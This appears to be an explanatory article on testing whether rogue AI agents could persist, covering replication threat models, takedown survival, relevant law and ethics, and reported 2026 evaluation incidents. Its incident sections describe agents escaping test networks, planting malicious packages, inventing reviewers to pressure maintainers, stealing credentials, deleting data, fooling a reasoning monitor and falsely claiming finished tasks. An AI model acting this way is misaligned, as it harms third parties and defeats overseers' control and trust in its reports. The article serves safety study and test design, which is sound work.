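# Simulated internets and mock economies for testing whether rogue AI agents could persist

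## What rogue agent persistence means and how it could be tested

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, browsing websites and sending messages. A rogue agent runs without the permission or control of any responsible person or organisation. It persists if it keeps operating despite bills, account closures and attempts to shut it down. Research on persistence is part of the wider study of loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. As of February 2026, they knew of persistence only from certain laboratory settings.

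Researchers have proposed, and partly built, closed environments for testing whether a rogue agent could persist. In these environments, the agent deals with imitation services, simulated people and defenders. A direct test would release the agent onto the open internet, where its efforts to earn money, hide and recover would harm real people.

### One imagined agent

Suppose an agent is running on a rented server without the knowledge of anyone responsible for it. It first has to pay for the server. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asks whether, if a graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs the model) costs a dollar an hour, the agent can earn a dollar an hour continuously and without help. At that price, one processor costs $720 over a thirty-day month, and a model that needs two costs $1,440. Earnings from a lucky first week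 would pay for only a limited number of hours, so the agent would have to keep earning.

To earn and spend money, the agent needs accounts. Before opening one, a bank or provider runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify the applicant's identity, and the agent has no legal identity to present. It also has to avoid notice, since a fraud team, a suspicious customer or an engineer reading logs could each end its operation.

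A takedown is an act by a provider, bank, defender or authority that closes an agent's account, server or source of money. Takedown recovery means restoring operation afterwards, and a tester can measure whether it happens, how fast, and at what cost. When a provider closes its server, the agent can recover only if copies of its software and its weights (the numbers that hold what the model learned in training) survive somewhere else, it still has money that the closure did not reach, and another provider will accept it.

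In computer security, "persistence" has an older and narrower meaning, which is keeping access to one machine, for example after a reboot. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a supervising program on the machine immediately restarted the agent. This helps if somebody stops the program, but not if a provider switches off the machine, which is the kind of obstacle that matters here.

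*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a similar hypothetical agent inside a developer's research systems. Over several weeks, the agent obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside servers. It later pays for more computing with cryptocurrency from bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws. A rogue agent's income could come from ordinary work like this, and a test that offers only criminal ways to earn would miss it.

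### Can it, and would it?

All of this work concerns both whether an agent could do these things if it tried, which the literature usually calls capability, and whether it would try, which is usually called propensity. People often misread results because they confuse the two. Bengio and colleagues add a condition outside the model, its deployment environment. An agent with access to cloud servers and permission to make payments has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, regardless of either system's capability or propensity.

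Most persistence research measures ability, and researchers sometimes deliberately keep inclination out of the measurement. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested early agents on tasks that included a simulated phishing attack, and the models often refused. Human overseers edited the refusals into statements of willingness and let the runs continue. They did this ten times in the phishing run, at about 6% of the agent's actions. This is a sound way to measure what a model can do, particularly since someone with access to the weights could train the refusals away, but it doesn't show what the model would have done without the edits.

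Whether refusals are counted can change a published success rate considerably. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a test server and install a working copy of an AI model there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. The published success rate of 33% excludes the refusals, and including them would lower it to about 15%. The 33% figure is the better estimate of ability. Neither figure is much evidence of whether the model would be inclined to do this unasked, because it was following an instruction, and refusing a request is different from never starting such a project on its own.

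Inclination may also come from a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that humans could deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and cites projects such as Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can even earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. If people will supply the goal, a finding that models rarely form it on their own is less comforting than it sounds. (An income is only part of persistence, of course. An agent that pays its bills may still have no answer to a closed account.)

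Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested, also complicates testing. In the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for replication skills, some models noticed they were in a simulated environment and then refused the task, and others claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. A score of zero from such a run may not mean that the model is unable to do the task.

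### From ARC Evals to the rogue replication threat model

The usual name for the cluster of skills that the imagined agent needs is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA: the ability to gain resources, make working copies of oneself and adjust to new obstacles without human help. The term comes from ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent organisation METR. In the team's 2023 report, Kinniment and colleagues counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do all of the following on its own:

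- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve them
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The agents of 2023 managed only the easiest of the twelve tasks in the report, so its lasting contribution is this definition.

The definition deliberately does not require that the system be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer. The researchers wanted a threshold that would still bound the danger after a leak or theft, when the weights are available to anyone and the escape has, in effect, already happened. Testers can sensibly begin a persistence test at the same point, with the agent already outside, and measure how long it lasts without first having to settle how it got there.

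Other organisations used slightly different definitions. OpenAI wrote of "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind of "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* compares the organisations' lists and finds self-replication on every one, alongside abilities such as gaining resources and self-improvement. The AI Security Institute divided the problem into whether an agent can obtain model weights, copy itself onto new computers, obtain resources, and persist. It defined persistence as keeping access to the new computers and evading a return to human control "for extended periods". The 2023 definition had no separate item for persistence and left survival under pressure to the general ability to change strategy, so a test built on that list could easily omit takedowns.

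*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), which METR published in November, gives survival a much larger role. A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm could happen, so that readers can judge which step is most likely to fail. In this one, AI agents first begin operating with no human in control, for instance after somebody steals or releases a model's weights. The agents earn money, spend it on computing power and grow in number. They evade the authorities' attempts to shut them down. Eventually there is a large population of agents that can do harm on a scale that a single agent could not.

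For income, the METR analysis considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. If rogue agents took 5% of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This shows that the market is large enough to sustain many agents, but the 5% is an assumption. A mock economy might help to test whether agents could win any share against human criminals, banks and wary accountants.

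To assess survival, the analysis considered scattered clusters of hidden computers. After consulting specialists, the METR team thought that agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. This conclusion, too, depends on a condition, which is that many copies sustain that competence at once over months.

The team found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication, but its members disagreed on whether replication would reach that scale. A rogue population would start with far less computing power than the leading AI companies, and it would become more visible as it did more work. However, graphics processors are spread across many owners and countries, and some sellers don't ask who is renting them. How hard takedown would be in practice remains disputed.

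ARA now has a smaller formal role in safety policies and evaluations, though this doesn't establish that agents can't persist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter level of protection. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint" and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases, and METR set aside its own evaluation threshold.

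### Copying once and lasting a month

Of the skills on these lists, self-replication has had the most dramatic demonstrations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) strictly defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, with weights, code and the software they run on, onto other machines without human supervision. Doing this once is a real technical achievement, but persistence requires the agent to keep operating over time.

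The trial by Air and colleagues illustrates the gap. In its most realistic version, an agent copied itself across three further servers, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A thirty-day month is about 270 times as long. The researchers rented the servers, so the agent did not have to pay for them, and each target had a planted weakness and no layers of defence. The researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working, so the trial does not show how long the chain could have continued. They also did not test whether the agent could keep its copies while someone tried to find and remove them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in two earlier replication studies. Neither showed sustained replication, without human help, across a realistic chain of obstacles such as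 acquiring resources and evading detection.

The longer an agent must persist, the more takedowns it has to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a takedown comes once a week and the agent has an 80% chance of recovering from each. Its chance of surviving four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the chance of recovering each time were 50%, its chance of surviving all four would be about 6%. An agent that looks robust in a test with one takedown may therefore be unlikely to last a month.

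Making copies of itself can improve an agent's chance of persisting. If three copies each have a 41% chance of lasting the month and fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 79%. But if all three draw on the same bank account, or a defender who finds one learns how to find the rest, three copies may be little more likely to persist than one. The chances will also change from week to week, because defenders learn from each takedown and the agent might too. Counting successful copies doesn't measure any of these effects. To measure them, a tester has to take things away from the agent and watch long enough to see what comes back.

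### The range of tests

Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may be unable to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. Researchers can instead use proxies, which are easier measurements that stand in for the ability of interest. The test designs differ mainly in which parts of the imagined agent's activity they include.

A mock service is an imitation of one outside service, such as email, a bank or a cloud provider, that keeps records and answers requests. A simulated internet is a closed network that imitates the public internet's sites, addresses and services but has no route to it. A mock economy is a closed set of buyers, sellers, prices and balances in which an agent can earn, spend, cheat and run out of money. The agent's opponents can be scripted defenders, which are programs that detect and remove agents by fixed rules, or live defenders, which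 are humans or AIs that investigate and change tactics during the test. Agents and defenders can compete on a cyber range, a closed network of machines built for attack and defence exercises.

| Test design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Single-step test | The agent attempts one necessary task, such as opening an account with a mock cloud provider. |
| Contained replication trial | The agent tries to install a working copy of itself on other machines inside a closed network. |
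| Copied internet | The agent works among imitation websites and services on a simulated internet. |
| Mock economy | The agent must cover its running costs by dealing with simulated customers, rivals and possible victims. |
| Contest with defenders | Scripted or live defenders find and remove the agent, and testers record whether and how it recovers. |
| Authorised live test | The agent acts on real services with the consent of the people affected, while overseers stand ready to step in. |

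Real experiments don't always fit one row. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a replication trial in which an automated process periodically reclaims computing resources by shutting down services that the agent has deployed. That process is a very simple scripted defender. For single-step tests, the AI Security Institute acknowledges that passing every component task does not show that an agent can put them together, though an agent that cannot do them all probably cannot replicate on its own.

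The oldest study in this literature is also the closest to an authorised live test. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023 browsed the real web and used real cloud accounts, and the target of the phishing task was a real student who had agreed to take part. Human overseers reviewed actions that could have effects outside the test, redirected the agent's emails to themselves and wrote the student's replies, so even in this study the researchers simulated the agent's contact with the public.

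## Laws and research ethics that bar tests on the open internet

If a tester released an AI agent onto the open internet with a little money and an instruction to keep itself running, the agent might defraud someone, open accounts under a false identity, run on other people's machines, or resist removal. Fraud and hacking laws in the United States and the United Kingdom cover most of this, although their drafters did not have AI agents in mind. The laws differ in how much they leave unsettled, particularly when the tester neither ordered nor expected a crime.

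### Fraud and false identities

If the agent advertises a service it doesn't intend to provide and a customer pays $50, the likely American charge is wire fraud. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023) applies to anyone who devises a scheme to get money through false promises and "transmits or causes to be transmitted" a message across state or national borders to carry it out. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The scheme doesn't have to succeed, so a tester who stopped the agent just before the customer paid could still be charged.

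The UK's *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a statement that one knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A tester's plan to refund every victim would not rule out the offence, because temporary losses count under the Act, and so does an intention to expose someone to a risk of loss. The plan could still affect whether the tester was dishonest, which English courts judge by the standards of ordinary decent people.

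The law on false identities is less straightforward. For its know-your-customer (KYC) check, a US bank must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's identity. British banks have similar duties under money laundering regulations. These rules bind the bank, and other laws apply to an applicant who lies. In the United States, using a real person's details to commit another crime can be identity theft. In the UK, typing a false name into a web form can be fraud even if no human reads it, because the Fraud Act covers statements submitted to machines.

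Under the Fraud Act, the gain or loss must be in money or other property. An agent that opened a free email account under an invented name might not commit fraud by doing so, but opening a bank account to collect the proceeds of a scam would probably be part of a fraud. The Act's separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly requires an intention not to pay in full. An agent that rented a server under an invented name and paid every bill would not commit that offence, though the provider could still close the account.

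In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal trial court considered researchers' plan to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. The court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The ruling is of limited use to someone testing persistence, because the researchers did not plan to take anyone's money or get past a bank's identity check.

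### Other people's machines and resistance to removal

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage, and the maximum sentence is two years. The maximum is ten years for unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. If the act creates a significant risk of serious damage, for example to supplies of money or energy, the maximum rises to 14 years, or life in the most serious cases.

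The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information, further a fraud or cause damage. It protects any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including some outside the United States, so in practice it covers most machines on the internet.

The Act's fraud provision does not apply to an agent that steals only computing time, if that time is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At the dollar an hour assumed earlier for a graphics processor, the agent would reach that limit after 5,000 hours, or about 208 days. But other parts of the Act could apply from the first hour, for instance if the agent read someone's files.

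Victims can also sue for compensation. One ground for a civil claim is $5,000 of loss within a year, and the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage as loss. An agent that broke into a server and did little else could still cost the owner more than $5,000 in staff time.

Neither the US nor the UK has a specific offence of resisting a takedown, so legality depends on how the agent resists. If a provider withdraws permission and the agent gets back in, the new access is likely to be unauthorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook without authorisation when it ignored a written demand to stop and worked around a technical block. In the UK, locking an administrator out of a machine could fall under the ban on unauthorised acts intended to hinder access to a program or data, even if the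 lockout is temporary. Returning to the same provider under another name raises the fraud questions again. Moving the agent to a backup server elsewhere would probably break no law if the tester had openly paid for that server.

### Who is liable when the agent acts

An AI agent is not a legal person in the United States or Britain, so a prosecutor would focus on the people who built or launched it. Using software to commit the act does not protect them, because wire fraud includes causing a message to be sent, the American hacking law includes knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command, and the British impairment offence includes causing an act to be done.

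The harder question is what the tester must have known or intended. If a tester instructs an agent to defraud people, the agent is a tool, much as if the tester had written the messages personally. The case is less clear if the tester tells the agent to stay running for thirty days by any available means. The tester intended the agent to survive, and may have realised that it could break into a server, without wanting it to or knowing when it did.

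Under the Computer Misuse Act, a prosecutor would not have to show that the tester had a particular computer in mind, and recklessness about impairing a computer can be enough. But the basic access offence and the impairment offence both require the person to know, when acting, that the access or act is unauthorised. A prosecutor might argue that the relevant act was launching the agent, and that the tester knew at that point that the agent would have to enter other people's machines. A defendant might answer that suspecting a break-in is different from knowing about one. How a court would rule on this is unsettled.

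If the agent's conduct surprised the tester, a conviction for an offence that requires knowledge or dishonesty would be even harder, though a victim might sue for negligence. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute acknowledged that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. As incidents accumulate, a tester who gives a similar agent open internet access can less easily claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

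People other than the tester can also be liable. If a company commits fraud, directors and managers who consented to or connived at it are also guilty under the Fraud Act. The Computer Misuse Act can apply if either the tester or the target machine is in the UK, so a tester in London whose agent broke into a server in Ohio could face proceedings in both the UK and the US.

According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian government review of an incident involving OpenAI's agents recommended considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. The government accepted the review's recommendations in November 2026. Testers cannot yet tell from that recommendation what the new offences would be, if any.

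### What consent can cover

Consent can make a live test lawful. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person's access is authorised if they are entitled to control that kind of access or have consent from someone who is. A cloud provider can therefore permit tests of its sign-up process, fraud checks and takedown team. Security firms already rely on such consent when clients hire them to attack the clients' own systems, usually from a written list of permitted targets.

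The provider cannot give the same permission for everyone who uses its services. It may own a physical server, but the customer renting that server normally decides who may read the customer's data. The provider also cannot agree, on a stranger's behalf, that an agent may deceive the stranger into paying for something. A bank cannot waive an identity check that the law requires, so a tester would probably need dummy accounts or help from the regulator to include a bank in a live test.

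An authorised live test within these limits might run as follows:

- A cloud provider agrees to host the agent and to close its server without warning during the month.
- The tester's organisation opens every account in its own name and caps the money available.
- Volunteers agree that an agent may approach them at some point, without learning which messages come from it.
- Overseers hold any message or payment that would reach someone outside the group.

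Tests run with participants' permission could provide good evidence on takedown recovery. They would provide much weaker evidence on income from deception, because volunteers who expect to be approached are more suspicious than ordinary customers and may not be risking their own money. There is no obvious way to ask people's permission for a fraud test without changing how they behave.

Honest trade is easier to test on the open internet. An operator can let an agent sell real work to strangers if the operator holds the accounts, describes the work truthfully and takes responsibility for the results. Such a test could measure whether the agent covers its costs. But the customers would be dealing with an identifiable business, so the test would not show whether an agent with no lawful owner could open such accounts.

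Permission also covers only the systems the agent was supposed to reach. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract can define a test's scope correctly while the environment is misconfigured. If a supposedly closed network has a route to the internet, the network owner's consent does not cover other people's systems that the agent can reach through it.

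### Protection for good-faith research

Neither hacking law contains a general exception for research. The American Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The British Act preserves powers that other legislation grants. These provisions give universities, companies and charities no special permission.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to improve the safety or security of that kind of system or its users.

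Testing whether a consenting provider's takedown process has a flaw could fit that description, but letting an agent defraud the public to see whether it can pay for a server would not, because the test requires the harm that the researcher is supposed to avoid. The policy guides federal prosecutors' discretion under one Act. It does not change the Act, bind state prosecutors or stop victims from suing. In England, prosecutors consider the public interest as part of the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, so researchers there also depend on a decision made after the test.

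In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts, because a provider's ordinary abuse controls may shut out someone whose job is to provoke dangerous behaviour. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies for this protection.

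A company's voluntary safe harbour would mainly secure access to its model for persistence tests. The company can waive its own right to sue, but not the rights of a bank, another cloud provider or a fraud victim, and it can't prevent a prosecution. A statutory safe harbour could go further, although a legislature would have difficulty justifying one that allowed researchers to take strangers' money. The legislature could more easily justify protecting tests that are designed to stay inside systems whose owners have consented, but accidentally cross a boundary despite reasonable precautions.

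### The Menlo Report and two field studies

Some tests would be wrong even if no prosecutor could find an offence. *The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security published as guidance for computing research, adapted three principles from earlier ethics guidance on medical and behavioural research and added a fourth. Its principles are:

- Respect for persons: treat people as able to make their own decisions, which normally means obtaining informed consent, and protect those who are less able to.
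- Beneficence: minimise probable harms, maximise probable benefits, and weigh them against each other.
- Justice: distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: investigate the legal position, be open about methods and results, and be accountable for them.

Computing research can harm people the researcher never meets, through the machines and data they depend on. The report therefore includes these people in the assessment even if they aren't research subjects in the usual sense. A persistence test on the open internet would affect many of them, including customers whose service slows down and staff who have to investigate.

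*Spamalytics* (2008), by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measured criminal income on the real internet by studying how often people buy from spam. The researchers joined the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, by running some of the relays that passed it instructions. They altered links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. The copy returned an error when a visitor tried to check out, and it didn't collect card details.

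Over 26 days, about 350 million pharmacy messages produced 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or roughly one for every 12 million messages. Those sales, about $105 a day, would be enough to rent four processors at the price assumed for the imagined agent, before subtracting the costs of the drugs and of running a botnet. The purchase rate would have been very hard to guess in a laboratory, and a mock economy with the wrong rate could make spam look far more or far less profitable than it is.

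The recipients did not consent, so the study is hard to reconcile with the principle of respect for persons. Its defence rests on beneficence. The researchers argued that the botnet would have sent the same messages without them, since the hijacked computers switched to other relays when one failed, and that redirecting buyers to a harmless site could only reduce harm. A tester who releases a new agent cannot use this argument, because without the tester there would be no agent and no victims. If criminals or rogue agents were already running such a scheme, though, researchers might be able to measure its earnings in a similar way.

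Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model first inferred the recipient's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. Users did not know they were in an experiment or talking to an AI, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

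The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. They defended the study by arguing that AI persuasion was an important risk, that a realistic test required people not to know about it, and that a human had checked each comment for harm. These arguments have some merit, but the university's ethics committee had recommended informing participants as far as possible and following the platform's rules, and the researchers did neither. After users complained, the university warned the lead researcher and the team decided not to publish, which also sacrificed much of the study's scientific benefit.

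This case shows that research ethics can reach well beyond the criminal law. The researchers used invented people to try to change minds, not to obtain money or property, so the UK offence of fraud by false representation would not have applied. The study still did badly against the Menlo principles, especially on consent and openness. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion less intrusively, using a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum and sending nothing to its users. That design can't capture live reactions, but it shows that part of the question could have been studied without deceiving anyone.

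### Official guidance on test environments

Moving a test into a closed environment solves these problems only if the environment stays closed. On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on this called *Securing AI testing environments*. It is for organisations that test the cyber abilities of AI models and agents, especially where the agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It mainly addresses the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

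The directorate asks testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown to check that operators can isolate a system or stop a test. The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is particularly relevant to persistence tests, in which a tester may have removed the model's tendency to refuse and given it a reason to avoid shutdown. Such an agent may ignore an instruction to stay inside the network, so it is much safer to use a network with no way out.

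The UK's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions after its incident. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by October 2026 it had tightened controls on internet access, reassessed the tests' design, and begun monitoring evaluations in real time, since reading the logs afterwards can't prevent harm. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued interim advice for anyone running AI agents, including testers. It recommends a robust sandbox, which controls what the agent can communicate with, and the ability to halt the agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. If the agent does contact outside systems, the operator should make its activity as easy as possible for others to trace back to them. This is sensible for any live test, but an agent that openly identifies its owner can't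 be tested on whether it would escape notice. To measure that, testers need imitation services and defenders who have agreed to look for the agent.

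## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

During 2026, AI agents in supposedly controlled tests broke into companies, deceived software developers and registered accounts under false names. Nobody designed the tests to study persistence, and the people affected had not consented, which raises the liability questions discussed above. But the incidents show what capable agents do when they encounter real sign-up forms and moderators.

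Most of the incidents happened during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. One common type is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Testers usually switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in public products, to measure what the underlying model can do.

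Most of the agents that ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* described as having escaped had used a connection that was already open. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had granted internet access on purpose, while access at Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, was open by mistake. Only OpenAI's agents escaped, by defeating a barrier between them and the internet. A routine network check could have caught the mistake at Irregular, but probably not the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited.

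### Internet access granted on purpose

On 25 July 2026, AISI began an evaluation comparing two cyber ranges, with 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI's own account (2026), the prompt listed the practice networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so problems with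 the prompt don't fully explain the misbehavior.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented people, including a supposedly independent reviewer, to pressure the maintainers into accepting it. A maintainer refused the change. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced AISI's timeline of the episode, which covers 34.5 hours.

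A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it in an isolated container, where the agent briefly gained control. It looked for GitHub credentials and tried to keep its access, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. This was persistence only in the narrow computer-security sense. The agent recovered nothing, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

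Some of what the agents created remained after their runs ended. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. The runs were therefore not independent, so 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave if it started with nothing.

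On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The activity had continued for up to three days because nobody was watching the evaluation itself, and the alert came from general monitoring. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

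AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Besides the live monitoring and tighter network controls described above, it decided to require testers to justify internet access and to check whether agents can solve each task by the intended route.

Agents also caused trouble outside cyber tests. Willison's running list of incidents includes OpenAI agents that had web access for a research exercise and exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The list also quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

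### Access left open by mistake

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic began searching its past cyber evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents across six of them. Irregular had built the evaluations involved in all three. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it available.

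In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and non-cyber tests. Anthropic reported no further cases of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had confused with a fictional one. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
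- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

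Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began the review, and notified the organisations in the first three incidents four days later. The two organisations it could reach at that point had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic initially attributed the attacks to the agents' belief that they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that the agents' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

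Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and added monitors that can block an action during a run. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the incidents, the blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after a run missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Reviewers of a persistence test should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

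BTW Media rightly cautions against dividing the incidents by the 141,006 runs to get a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, date, configuration and opportunity to reach the internet. The first search also missed a case. Irregular's own figure, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, has a similar weakness, since it doesn't measure how often an agent would use an open connection when it had a good reason to.

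OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google also said it had not considered the incidents serious enough to disclose. According to Willison, Google had known about them since July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

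### The fictional company with a real website

The mistake that affected Opus 4.7 arose in an exercise Irregular had designed, in which an agent helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. The instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the agent would find the simulated target. Irregular had checked whether the name was in use but missed a little-known website with a matching address.

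*Addressing Recent Incidents*, a postmortem Irregular published in August, reports that most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models targeted the real website. In Anthropic's four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target before targeting the real website. Such mistakes usually came hundreds of turns into a run, so a short rehearsal would probably not have revealed the problem.

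In a related problem that network engineers call a name collision, a computer tries to look up a name from a private network, but the request goes to the public naming system instead. *Internal Domain Name Collision 2.0* (Caturegli, 2025) quotes this definition from a 2013 text by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. People can make a similar mistake in capture-the-flag contests. Coldwind recalls rare cases in which players contacted real people with matching names and demanded the flag.

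Irregular proposed rechecking names before each run, because people register new websites all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*) that this would help only if the real site had appeared after Irregular wrote the exercise. Irregular had also blamed human oversight and the site's obscurity, and Woodward complained that Irregular never established which explanation was correct.

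Critics also objected that Irregular gave no total number of incidents and that outsiders could not verify its findings. They had good reason to be dissatisfied, since Irregular attributed the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic had described three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular promised a paper on safer practices, but its postmortem gave other testers little they could check.

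A tester can make sure a fictional company's web address doesn't belong to someone else by registering it before using it. Internet standards also reserve endings such as ".test", which nobody can register for a public website, but an agent might take such an ending as a sign that it is in a test. Neither measure protects real sites with similar names. In one of Irregular's runs, a model ended up on a site with a somewhat similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted there.

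The stronger protection is a closed network in which every domain name leads to a server that the tester controls. At the start of each run, an automatic check can try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if it gets a response. This is especially important for a simulated internet that copies real banks and shops, because it uses domain names that belong to real businesses, and a leak could send the agent to them.

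### A barrier defeated

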